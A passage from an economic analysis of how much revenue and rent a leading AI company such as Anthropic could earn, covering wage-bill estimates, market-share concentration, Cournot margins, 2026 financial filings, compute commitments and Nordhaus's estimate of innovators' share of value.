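The top row corresponds to today's spending of about $200 billion, if all of it replaced human work at a fifth of the cost. The firm in the 10% row is about as large relative to the economy as Anthropic would be in 2030 on the slowing path.

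It's also unclear how many companies the $3 trillion covers. The footnote refers to a single company, but the sentence it belongs to refers to AI companies, chip companies and perhaps application companies. That sentence puts their revenue, together or separately, at about $3 trillion a year, their value at about $30 trillion and some people's fortunes "well into the trillions". If ten firms shared the $3 trillion equally, each would have $300 billion, less than half of Walmart's revenue. Adding the revenue of chip makers and AI firms would also count some of the money twice.

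The fortunes fit a single company better. The value of $30 trillion is ten times revenue, close to the ratio for Apple or Alphabet. A founder with 1.8% of such a company, the share each of Anthropic's founders owns, would have $540 billion. A founder with a 48% stake, like Musk's in SpaceX, would have over $14 trillion. If ten companies split the $30 trillion, even that stake would be worth only about $1.4 trillion. The footnote's arithmetic is also explicitly for one company, so the single-company reading is more natural, though the essay is ambiguous.

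The estimate also depends on which countries are counted. US employees earned about $13 trillion in 2025, according to Roger Montgomery, a fund manager. At Amodei's percentages, one firm would have revenue of $650 billion from American customers, which is 2% of US GDP and about the same as Walmart's revenue. Most of the $3 trillion would come from other countries. To have revenue of 9% of US GDP, a firm would therefore need a quarter of the market in countries that may prefer a supplier of their own.

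Epoch AI made a more modest calculation of the same type for OpenAI in 2025. It assumed that tasks people can do remotely account for 20% of world GDP of $110 trillion, that AI makes those tasks 10% more productive, and that OpenAI collects 10% of the gain:

$110 trillion × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.10 = $220 billion

Epoch AI's estimate is less than a tenth of Amodei's, mainly because it treats AI as a tool that helps workers. A company pays a small fraction of its lawyers' salaries for a better tool, but it might pay up to their full salaries for AI that replaces them. Epoch AI calls its inputs speculative and notes that estimates of the productivity gain vary widely and that some are negative.

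### The "$30 trillion market"

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market was worth more than $30 trillion. A company's total addressable market is the revenue it would have if it sold to every possible customer and had no competitors. Companies usually base the estimate on existing spending on a type of product, such as business software, but Anthropic reportedly based its estimate on all the work that AI models could do.

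The figure is therefore a ceiling on spending. Forecasting one firm's revenue also requires estimates of how much cheaper AI would be than people, how much of the work buyers would hand over to it, and what share of the spending the firm would win. At 20% of human cost, the $30 trillion of work would sell for $6 trillion, and a firm with a 25% share would have $1.5 trillion in revenue. If buyers handed over only a tenth of the work, the firm's revenue would be $150 billion, which is less than Anthropic projects for 2028.

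Other companies have made similar claims. In 2019 Uber put its market at $6 trillion by counting all travel by private car and public transport. Its 2025 revenue was about $50 billion, less than 1% of that. SpaceX claimed a $28.5 trillion market when it went public in 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* objects that companies have stretched the definition of their markets so far that the figure is no longer a meaningful limit.

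Anthropic must be counting work around the world in its $30 trillion claim, because the whole American wage bill is less than half that. The claim amounts to a quarter of world GDP, or half of all labour income, which is high but not absurd as an estimate of the work AI could eventually do. Fred Hickey, an investment newsletter editor whom Nolan quotes, thought the claim absurd because he compared it with US GDP, which is only $32.5 trillion. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist who also spoke to Nolan, expects professional investors to read the claim as a mission statement and build their own forecasts. He worries more about small investors, who may take it literally.

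### Too low, or circular?

People who expect AI to transform the economy can argue that $3 trillion is too low. Amodei keeps the amount of work fixed at today's level even though its price falls by 80%, and he says himself that demand would almost certainly expand. How much difference this makes depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, total spending on AI labour is

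$60 trillion × 0.20^(1 − ε)

With ε at 0, this gives total spending of $12 trillion, which is Amodei's figure. With ε at 0.5, total spending is about $27 trillion, and the firm with a quarter of the market has revenue of $6.7 trillion. With ε at 1, buyers spend the whole $60 trillion, and the firm's revenue is $15 trillion.

The economy might also be far larger by then. Amodei has suggested that powerful AI could bring growth of 10–20% a year, and ten years at 15% would roughly quadruple the economy. This is a good objection to the dollar figure but a weaker one to the ratio. If wages would otherwise have grown in line with GDP, the firm's revenue would also quadruple and would still be 2.5% of world GDP.

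Sceptics object that the calculation is circular, since those making it assume an AI that can do everyone's job and then conclude that selling it would be lucrative. In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, calls market-size claims a "gaming tool" for founders, venture capitalists and bankers. He describes bankers' estimate of a $22 trillion market for xAI, the AI business inside SpaceX, as "more hallucination than estimate". He also criticises the trend method, saying that a year of fast growth is no reason to buy Anthropic at any price.

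The charge of circularity is fair if someone uses the $3 trillion as a forecast. Amodei says it would follow from building AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and he argues separately, from the steady improvement of models, that such AI is likely within a few years. The calculation doesn't support that argument. It shows which inputs matter, and a sceptic can put in a different *f* and see the result.

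Today's revenue is weak evidence about *f* because the price of AI work is also uncertain. If AI does a task for 2% of what a person would cost, rather than 20%, today's $200 billion pays for 17% of the world's work instead of 1.7%. If AI did every job at 2% of human cost, it would bring in only $1.2 trillion, or 1% of world GDP, and a firm with a quarter of that revenue would have $300 billion. Even very capable AI could therefore earn modest revenue if competition drives the price down far enough.

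### Comparing the estimates

The trend method estimates how fast revenue grows and the wage-bill method estimates its limit, so together they show how long a given growth rate could last. Anthropic's run-rate would have to grow 37-fold to reach $3 trillion, which would take a little over three years if revenue tripled every year, about five if it doubled and almost fourteen if it grew by 30%. Tripling until 2030 would take the firm past $6 trillion, more than double Amodei's figure. The bottom row of the 2030 table therefore requires either that AI does nearly all paid work within four years and a single firm gets over half the market, or that cheap AI makes people buy much more work than they do now.

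A third estimate comes from share prices. Damodaran calculated the revenue Anthropic would need to justify a value of $2 trillion, the value expected before it went public. He assumed that investors require a 10% annual return and that Anthropic keeps 30% of its revenue as operating profit after tax. Anthropic would need close to $1.2 trillion if the AI market matures in ten years and close to $2 trillion if it takes fifteen. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion in late November, so by the same arithmetic it would need about $660 billion in 2036 in the ten-year case. That would be 1.2% of US GDP if GDP grows 5% a year until then.

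This is a little below the revenue of Alphabet or Apple relative to GDP today, and far below 9%. Investors who buy at that price are betting that Anthropic will become about as large as today's biggest technology companies. But at a profit margin of 15% instead of 30%, Anthropic would need about $1.3 trillion in revenue, or 2.5% of GDP, to be worth the same.

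## How much of the market one firm can keep

Amodei's estimate of $3 trillion in revenue would give one firm a quarter of all spending on AI. Anthropic's share *s* is already about 34%, based on third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and worldwide spending of nearly $50 billion a quarter. OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was about $10 billion (Rike and Buchanan 2026, *AI to ROI News & Analysis*), or about 20% of spending. Shares calculated this way would add up to more than 100% across all sellers, because some of Anthropic's sales go to companies that resell its models inside their own products, and the spending estimate counts those sales only once.

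These shares change quickly. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that OpenAI had 39% of the market at the end of 2023, and that Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models, had another 30%. In an interview published as *Full Transcript*, Azeem Azhar, the founder of Exponential View, estimated that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. Anthropic's share of that was 17–19%. In less than three years the leader's share has roughly halved, and the lead has passed to a company that was too small to list separately in 2023.

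### Why one firm might win

In 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, Vipra and Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. In a natural monopoly, one firm can serve all the customers more cheaply than two or more firms could.

Vipra and Korinek's main reason was that training a model is expensive and copying it is almost free. Suppose training costs $10 billion and serving each user costs $100 a year. A firm with 100 million users spends $20 billion in the first year, or $200 per user. A firm with an equally good model and 20 million users spends $12 billion, or $600 per user. If both charge $300 a year, the large firm makes a profit of $10 billion and the small one loses $6 billion. Vipra and Korinek expected this cost advantage to matter only at the frontier.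 Weaker models need fewer chips and less specialised staff, so they expected many firms to compete there.

A firm can also learn from its users, whose questions and corrections become training data. Korinek and Vipra think this effect is fairly weak, because user data is not the main source of improvement. A firm that is behind can gain on the leader if each batch of data helps much less than the one before. Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, gives user data more weight in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). He notes that a firm collects this data as a by-product of serving customers, and rivals cannot easily buy it.

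Switching costs protect whichever firm a customer chose first. A user who changes assistants starts again without a record of past conversations. A company that changes coding agents has to set up permissions again, reconnect the agent to other software and repeat its tests. Nagle and Yue (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of competing models. Closed models, which only their makers or licensed partners can run, processed 80% of the tokens even though they cost six times as much as open-weight models on average. Part of that premium pays for better models and reliable service, so it's an upper limit on the cost of switching.

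Compute is another obstacle for newcomers. Nvidia made 98% of data centre AI chips in early 2024, by one estimate that Korinek and Vipra cite. The large cloud companies have invested in the AI firms that rent their machines. Three cloud companies hold 63% of the cloud market, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain. Moonshot AI, a Chinese firm, released a model close to the frontier in July 2026 and within days had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the capacity to serve them. Google designs its own chips, owns a cloud business and can put its models into software that people already use, so the eventual winner might be a firm whose main income comes from something other than AI.

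The last force is specific to AI. Models now do much of the programming for the next model, so a firm with better models than its rivals can improve them faster. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and think it could let the leader keep pulling ahead, as long as improvements don't become harder to find too quickly.

A lead can become more valuable without getting longer. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, six months behind. If AI makes research four times as fast for both, the rival is still six months behind, but those six months now contain two years of progress at the old pace, so customers would notice a much larger difference between the two models. The effect is weaker if the leader sells its best model to everyone, because the rival's engineers can then use it too.

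### Why leads have been short

The 2023 prediction looked wrong within a year. By September 2024, fourteen companies had models that beat the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra described a market in which prices barely covered the cost of running the models. In blind tests, users preferred the top-ranked model to the second-ranked one only 52% of the time. xAI reached third place 17 months after its founding.

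A price war among AI firms is consistent with both lasting competition and a future monopoly. Many online platforms also began with low prices and heavy losses, but eventually most competitors ran out of money, and the few that survived could raise their prices.

Open-weight models make it harder for the surviving firms to raise prices. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the model that overwhelmed the company's servers, ranked third on a widely used index of model quality, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. It was not especially cheap, partly because it used about twice as many tokens as the typical model. Running the index's tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, $3,443 with OpenAI's best model and $5,631 with Anthropic's. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another Chinese firm, cost $712 but had scored about five points below the best closed model. Customers who can accept a model a few months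 behind the frontier therefore save far more than those who need one close to the frontier.

*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an open-weight model limits prices even when nobody switches to it. A closed firm can charge no more than the price of the open alternative, plus what its own model's better quality is worth to the customer, plus the cost of switching. That quality advantage shrinks each time a better open-weight model comes out.

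Taboga estimates that closed models from the four leading US firms processed 64% of the tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025 and 23% in July 2026. Their usage still grew almost fortyfold, because total usage grew more than a hundredfold. If these models still cost six times as much per token as other models, that 23% of tokens would bring in about 64% of spending. OpenRouter handles less than 1% of the market, and its users are developers who have chosen a service that makes switching easy. The figures show that customers with low switching costs do leave, but not how many such customers there are.

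Many customers want more than a model. Banks and hospitals want a supplier they can sue, and some governments have barred their officials from using Chinese services. When Kimi K3 came out, shares in two other Chinese AI firms, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell 35% and 17%, while futures tied to Anthropic's value fell 1.8%. Taboga thinks investors saw the greatest danger for firms that sell a model and little else, but he warns that chip stocks were also falling that week and the war with Iran had flared up again.

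Rivals can also train on the leader's outputs, which is known as distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese firms of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for Kimi K3. Taboga gives a reason to doubt that copying works well for long tasks. If an imitator has a small chance *q* of straying from the original's path at each step, the chance that it strays at least once in *T* steps is

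1 − (1 − *q*)^*T*

If a model distilled from another model's outputs has an independent 0.5% chance of error at each step, its chance of making at least one error is about 5% over 10 steps and 63% over 200. The original model learned during training to recover from its own mistakes, but the imitator saw mostly examples in which nothing had gone wrong. Firms that keep their models closed also hide most of the models' intermediate reasoning, which would be the most useful part to copy. Distillation probably shortens a lead on short test questions more than on work that takes an AI agent several hours.

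Customers can also divide their work among several suppliers. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. But most of these firms gave over 90% of their work to one model and seem to have been trying out the others. The leading model on OpenRouter usually kept its place for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025. Software that routes requests between models makes switching easier, according to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), although many large companies still depend on one supplier.

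### Prices for the same capability

GPT-4 was the best model available in March 2023. The table shows what it cost to match it later.

| Date | Model at least as good as GPT-4 | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $30 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $10 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | $5 |
| February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.10 |

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports a 300-fold fall in prices in under two years, and Demirer and colleagues find a fall of about 1,000-fold for models that were state of the art in 2023. The price of the best model has fallen much less. Claude Fable 5, one of the two best public models in July 2026, cost $10 per million input tokens, a third of GPT-4's price, and newer models tend to use more tokens for each task. Du finds almost no steady trend in flagship prices. The average price customers pay per token has also stayed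 about the same, because they keep moving to better models.

Firms therefore charge high prices for new capabilities, but not for long. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, and charged $15 per million input tokens. Four months later the Chinese firm DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on mathematics and science tests, and charged $0.55. Du concludes that OpenAI's price reflected market power rather than high costs. This conclusion goes too far, because Du also attributes DeepSeek's low costs to a more efficient design, which OpenAI may not have had.

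Many customers don't need the best model. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers use models close to the frontier, while people who want translation or role-play mostly use much weaker ones. Even a firm that monopolized the frontier might therefore receive much less than 100% of AI spending.

Price cuts continued in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic cut some prices roughly in half, according to SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch report. Growth in American companies' AI spending fell from 42% in July to 1.5% across August and September, even though the companies used more tokens. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that spending rose 1.65% in October.

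### From market share to margin

In 1838, the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published a model that links a firm's market share to its price-cost margin, the part of the price above the cost of making one more unit. In the model, firms sell identical products, and each decides how much to produce while taking its rivals' output as given.

Let *P* be the price, *c* the cost of one more unit, *q* the firm's output and *Q* the output of all firms together. If the firm sells one more unit, it receives *P*, but the price of everything it sells falls slightly, by an amount *d*. It therefore expands until *P* − *dq* = *c*. Rearranging and dividing by *P* gives

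(*P* − *c*)/*P* = *dq*/*P* = (*q*/*Q*) × (*dQ*/*P*)

The first bracket on the right is the firm's share *s*. The second is the percentage by which the price falls when total output rises by 1%, which is one divided by the price elasticity of demand, ε. So

margin = *s*/ε

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity just above 1, and the table also shows the results for 2.

| Number of equal firms | Each firm's share | Margin if ε = 1.1 | Margin if ε = 2 | One firm's margin as a share of all AI spending (ε = 1.1) |
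|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 91% | 50% | 91% |
| 3 | 33% | 30% | 17% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 5% | 0.9% |

The last column is the share times the margin, or *s*²/ε. Because the share is squared, a firm with a third of the market earns 11 times as much above its running costs as a firm with a tenth. These earnings are not rent, because the firm must pay for training and research out of them.

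The industry's average margin is the sum of the squared market shares divided by ε, as Nayebi (2025) notes in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*. With shares in percent, that sum is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to measure concentration. It is 10,000 for a monopoly and 1,000 for ten equal firms. Du calculates that it fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from about two equal firms to about five. Du's shares probably measure usage rather than spending, since DeepSeek has 13% despite its very low prices. Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares of spending alone give an index of about 1,550, so the market is at least as concentrated as one with six or seven equal firms. *Artificial Intelligence* gives only about 490, but that counts the frontier models each organisation released, whether or not anyone paid for them.

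The Cournot formula can also show how many firms the market has room for. With *n* equal firms and total spending *R*, each firm has revenue of *R*/*n* and a margin of 1/(*n*ε), so it earns *R*/(*n*²ε) before the cost of training. If each must spend *F* a year to stay at the frontier, the largest number that can cover their costs is

*n* = √(*R*/(ε*F*))

With spending of $200 billion a year and ε at 1.1, the market supports six firms if staying at the frontier costs $5 billion a year, three if it costs $20 billion and only one if it costs $50 billion. The number of firms rises over time only if spending on AI grows faster than the cost of training. Korinek and Vipra report that the cost of compute for leading models roughly tripled every year, and that the generative AI market was worth about $3 billion in 2023. If the market is now close to $200 billion, it has grown about fourfold a year,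 which would explain why there are more competitors now than in 2023. The two market estimates come from different sources, so the comparison is rough. If spending doubled each year while training costs kept tripling, the number of firms the market could support would fall by about a fifth each year.

The Cournot model describes AI poorly, partly because AI firms set prices and let customers decide how much to buy. If two firms sold identical models and customers could switch freely, each would undercut the other until the price covered only the cost of running the model. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), suppliers with no switching costs to protect them end up with nothing and leave the market. Cournot is a better guide when firms must build capacity before they can sell it, and the shortage of compute makes that fairly realistic.

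The products are not identical either. Demirer and colleagues found that new models in Anthropic's Sonnet family mainly took customers from older Sonnet models. A firm with loyal customers can have a small share and a high margin, which is impossible under the formula. The formula also leaves out open-weight models, whose makers may give them away to sell something else. Competition from these models can hold a monopolist's margin far below 91%.

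The elasticity is also uncertain. Demirer and colleagues measured how customers respond when one supplier of a model changes its price. Switching to another supplier of the same model is easier than using less AI, so the elasticity for the whole market is probably lower in the short run, perhaps below 1. The formula would then give a monopolist a margin above 100%, which is impossible. In practice, a monopolist would raise its price until customers turned to something else, such as human workers. Over several years the elasticity is probably higher, because cheaper AI lets people build new products around it.

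### A range for *s*

A share of about 30% is a reasonable central estimate for the leading firm over the next several years. It is close to Anthropic's share today and to Amodei's 25%, and it fits a market that supports a handful of firms with different strengths. If open-weight models remain only a few months behind and most customers find them good enough, the leader might have 10%. If one firm's research gets far ahead of its rivals', it might have 70%, about the share that depended on OpenAI's models at the end of 2023. The lead has changed often since then, which makes 10% more likely than 70%. But those changes happened before AI could do much of the research itself, so they are weaker evidence about the 2030s.

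Politics makes a worldwide market share much above 70% unlikely for any one firm. Chinese organisations released 48% of the frontier models in 2025 and American ones 41%, according to *Artificial Intelligence*. Neither country is likely to let a firm from the other run much of its economy, so even a firm that won every market open to it would probably serve only part of the world.

### Signs that a lead has become permanent

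A large share of revenue in one quarter is poor evidence of a lasting lead. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* that OpenAI was already winning back American companies from Anthropic in August 2026. Keeping customers while a rival had a clearly better model would be stronger evidence, since it would show that they stay for reasons other than quality.

Another test is whether a firm can raise the price of an existing model after competitors have matched its performance. If it can, its customers cannot easily leave. The leading firms have mostly had to cut prices when rivals caught up.

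The time rivals need to match a new model matters more than the current difference in test scores. DeepSeek needed about four months to match OpenAI's reasoning model. If that interval grew to two years while rivals were still spending heavily, it would be strong evidence of a permanent lead, especially on long tasks, where copying works worst. Well-funded competitors leaving the market would also suggest a permanent lead. Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired away the leaders of three smaller AI firms in 2024, and Korinek and Vipra suggest this was partly because those firms could no longer afford to keep up.

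The hardest sign to observe is that a firm's unreleased models are speeding up its research. Outsiders might see its new models arrive faster while its rivals' schedules stayed the same. But a firm that far ahead might also stop selling its best model to keep competitors' engineers from using it. Public prices and test scores would then understate its lead, and outsiders could measure the lead only with access to its internal models.

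## How much of the revenue is rent

A firm with a lasting lead can charge high prices, but how much it keeps depends on its costs. Anthropic had revenue of $28.5 billion between April and September 2026. Its rent for those six months was between zero and about $2 billion, depending on how we treat its programme for matching employees' charitable gifts, so the rent margin, *m*, was 0–7% before tax.

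### Deducting the costs in order

The first cost is the compute that answers customers' requests. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on it in the first half of 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), or 15% of revenue. The resulting 85% margin over running costs is far above the 31% that the Cournot formula gives for a firm with Anthropic's market share. Either customers see its models as different from rivals' models, or the shortage of compute is keeping prices up. The $2.4 billion may also leave out some running costs, such as serving people who use Claude for free.

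The second cost is compute for training and research. Anthropic's whole compute bill for the half-year was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), so at least $6.5 billion, or 40% of revenue, went on something other than paying customers. (Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research compute alone. That is more than the whole compute bill, so it must include other research costs such as salaries.)

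The table continues the deduction for the two latest quarters, in billions of dollars.

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| All compute | 5.6 (48%) | 9.9 (58%) |
| Salaries, cloud partners' cut and other costs | 3.8 (33%) | 4.6 (27%) |
| Adjusted operating profit | 2.2 (19%) | 2.5 (15%) |
| Pay in shares and donation matching | 1.2 (11%) | 3.1 (18%) |
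| Operating profit | 1.0 (8%) | −0.6 (−3%) |

Anthropic prefers adjusted profit, but that figure overstates rent because it excludes pay in shares. Such pay is a real cost, since shareholders give up part of the company to keep the staff. Some of it is itself rent, which goes to scarce engineers instead of the owners.

The donation programme is harder to classify. It cost $2.0 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It is a cost if it helps keep employees at the firm, but a use of rent if the company chose to give the money away. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about 8% of revenue in both quarters.

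The last deduction is a normal return on capital. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion of it, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, so it had used about $9.4 billion. An 8% return on that is about $0.4 billion for six months, or 1.3% of revenue. The remaining cash needs no deduction because operating profit already excludes the interest it earns. The deduction will grow as Anthropic spends the money. Its listing in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If Anthropic put $200 billion into chips and data centres, the normal return would be $16 billion a year, about a fifth of its current run-rate revenue.

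*m* also depends on how a firm accounts for the cut that cloud companies take from its sales. Anthropic includes the cut in its revenue, while OpenAI leaves it out for some sales, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). If a firm earns $10 of rent on a $100 sale and the cloud company takes $20, *m* is 10% by Anthropic's method and 12.5% by OpenAI's. The firm's share *s* is smaller by OpenAI's method, so the product of *m* and *s* is the same.

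The other convention, which matters more, is that accountants deduct training costs as the firm spends the money, although the model earns its revenue later. Anthropic's total compute bill for the second half of 2025 was only about $5 billion. If the models trained in that period produced the sales of early 2026, matching costs with revenue would add at least $1.5 billion, or 9% of revenue, to profit for the first half of 2026. That gain would disappear if revenue and training costs stopped growing.

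### Why the $80 billion loss says almost nothing about rent

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, almost five times its revenue, but its operating loss was only $0.7 billion. Nearly all the difference came from convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares.

Suppose investors lend a company $10 billion and can exchange the loan for shares worth $10 billion at the time. If the company's value triples, the lenders can claim shares worth $30 billion. Accounting rules can require the company to report the loan at that higher value and record the $20 billion increase as a loss, even though it has paid out no additional money.

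Such revaluations made up $72.4 billion of Anthropic's loss, and Parekh attributes another $8.8 billion to similar accounting on agreements to sell notes. The loss was large because investors had raised their estimate of Anthropic's future profits, which means the outlook for rent had improved. The notes affect how the rent will be divided, since their holders get a larger part of the company and earlier shareholders a smaller one, but they don't affect the total amount of rent.

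The third quarter followed the same pattern, with revaluation accounting for $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion net loss, according to Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. Mowshowitz points out that the notes are effectively shares already, so these charges should soon end.

### Where the compute money goes

Anthropic has promised its suppliers far more than it has paid them so far. Google has the strongest position among them. Anthropic has committed about $161 billion to five-year leases on Google-designed chips, supplied through the chip company Broadcom, and about $121 billion to Google's cloud services. Together these are nearly a third of its total spending commitments. SpaceX, whose AI business competes with Anthropic, is also a supplier, and Parekh reports that AI produced SpaceX's first profit as a public company.

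OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, and close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI, as Google and Amazon own part of Anthropic. These companies can collect AI rent as suppliers even if they never collect it as shareholders.

The table gives operating profit as a share of revenue in the last full financial year for companies at each stage of the supply chain.

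| Company | What it supplies | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chip designs and complete systems | about 60% |
| TSMC | Manufacturing of chips for Nvidia and most of its rivals | about 51% |
| SK Hynix | Memory chips | about 49% |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing | about 35% |

An 8% return on capital would equal roughly a tenth of TSMC's revenue but a twentieth of Nvidia's, because Nvidia, unlike TSMC, does not have to build factories. Subtracting that return from Nvidia's profit leaves rent of about half its revenue, a higher share than at any AI firm.

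These margins give a rough estimate of where a customer's dollar goes. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) also reports this figure. If a cloud company received all 58 cents and earned Amazon's margin, it would keep 20 cents. If it spent four-fifths of the remaining 38 cents on equipment at Nvidia's margin, Nvidia would keep 18 cents. Together, the two suppliers would make 38 cents of operating profit on each dollar of Anthropic's revenue, while Anthropic lost 3 cents. This is an upper estimate, because Anthropic runs many of its models on chips designed by Google and Amazon, and a customer of its size probably pays less than the average cloud customer.

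AI users are not yet paying for most of Nvidia's profit. Nvidia earned $120 billion in the year to January 2026, equal to more than half of current annual spending on generative AI. Its profit can be this large only because cloud companies are buying chips for sales they expect in later years. If those sales never come, the cloud companies' shareholders will have paid for Nvidia's rents.

### Who holds the scarce input

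Rent goes to whoever controls the input that is hardest to expand or replace. In 2026 that has mostly been compute. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term contracts, which the company says costs much more than capacity it reserves years ahead. If the short-term compute cost 50% more than reserved capacity, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra, or 10% of its revenue. Without that extra cost, its operating loss would have been a profit of about 6% of revenue.

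Chip scarcity may not last. SK Hynix had an operating margin of about −24% in 2023, when there was too much memory on the market, and +49% two years later. Memory makers respond to high prices by building factories, and prices fall when the factories open. Nvidia's position has lasted longer because customers have written their software for its chips, but Google and Amazon now have alternatives. TSMC makes chips for all three, so it would remain important if Nvidia lost its lead.

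Martens (2024), in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, cites estimates that electricity made up 4–6% of the cost of training models such as GPT-4, while staff and chips made up most of the rest. At 5%, a tripling of the electricity price would raise the total cost by 10%. Because the share is so small, an AI firm would pay several times the normal price for power before leaving its chips idle. Power could therefore be a source of rent for the owner of a site with a working grid connection, who could charge a great deal. The cost of building a gas plant next to the data centre limits how much the owner could charge.

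The rent would move to AI firms if compute were plentiful and only one or two firms had a model that customers wanted. If many firms had equally good models and compute stayed scarce, they would bid against each other for chips, and most of the rent would go to the suppliers of compute. A company that owns both its model and its compute avoids this problem. Martens points out that Google does not pay a chip supplier's mark-up on its own processors, so with the same prices and customers its *m* would be higher than Anthropic's. Anthropic is moving in that direction by leasing chips directly and filling data centres that others operate, which saves part of the cloud companies' margin but needs much more capital.

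### Nordhaus's 2%

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in American businesses outside farming captured about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations from 1948 to 2001. An innovation lowers costs. If competition is perfect, prices fall by just as much and the innovator gains nothing. If prices fall by less, profits rise above a normal return. Nordhaus therefore estimated how much of the gain innovators kept by comparing profits with productivity growth.

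He estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the gain at first and judged that this advantage faded by about 20% a year. Society keeps the lower costs, while the innovator's extra profit runs out. If a year's gain is worth $1, future years count for less at a discount rate of ρ, the first-year capture is α and the advantage fades at rate λ, then the innovator's part of the total value is

α × ρ/(ρ + λ)

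With α at 7%, λ at 20% and ρ at 9%, the result is 2.2%.

The 2.2% is a share of social value, so converting it to *m* requires an assumption about prices. If AI does a job for 20% of what a person would charge, each dollar spent on AI saves the buyer $4. Rent would be 2.2% of that saving, or about 9 cents per dollar of AI spending, and model developers would share it with chip makers and cloud companies. In Amodei's extreme case, where buyers pay $12 trillion for work that now costs $60 trillion, total rent would be about $1.1 trillion a year.

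The conversion fails when AI is very cheap. If AI costs 2% of the human price, each dollar spent on it saves the buyer $49. Nordhaus's average share for innovators is 2.2%, and 2.2% of $49 is $1.08, more than the buyer paid. Innovators' share of the value would therefore have to be below his average even if they had no costs.

AI firms seem to lose their advantage much faster than Nordhaus's average innovator did. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's reasoning model in four months. If λ is 100%, which leaves a little over a third of the advantage after a year, the innovator's share falls to 0.6%. The share captured in the first year, α, may be higher, though. A firm that charges 20% of the human price and spends 15% of its revenue on running the model keeps 17 cents of every dollar's worth of work before research costs. With α at 17% and λ at 100%, the innovator's share is 1.4%. That is still close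 to Nordhaus's result, but it depends on Amodei's assumed price and on a decay rate that would be almost zero if the firm had a permanent lead. With no decay, the firm would keep the full 17%.

The 2.2% is also an average over successes and failures across the whole economy. Apple and Microsoft captured far more than the average, and most inventors captured nothing. Nordhaus counted only profits, so he missed rent that engineers received as pay. His estimate is a good reason to expect that AI's customers will get most of its benefits, but it is a weak guide to how much the most successful firm will keep, since that firm is by definition an exception.

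### Costs fixed before the revenue arrives

On 10 November EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments had reached $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute. Payments of $70.7 billion fall due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with most of the rest spread over 2031 to 2045. Some contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning Anthropic owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the computers. Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of the $630 billion in its seven largest supply contracts.

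Kahn points out that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted sales yet to deliver, and it had committed about $65 for every dollar its customers had committed.

Between October 2027 and the end of 2030, the payments average about $117 billion a year. The table shows the resulting profit if all other costs are 30% of revenue.

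| Revenue | Committed compute | Other costs | Profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $117 billion | $90 billion | $93 billion | 31% |
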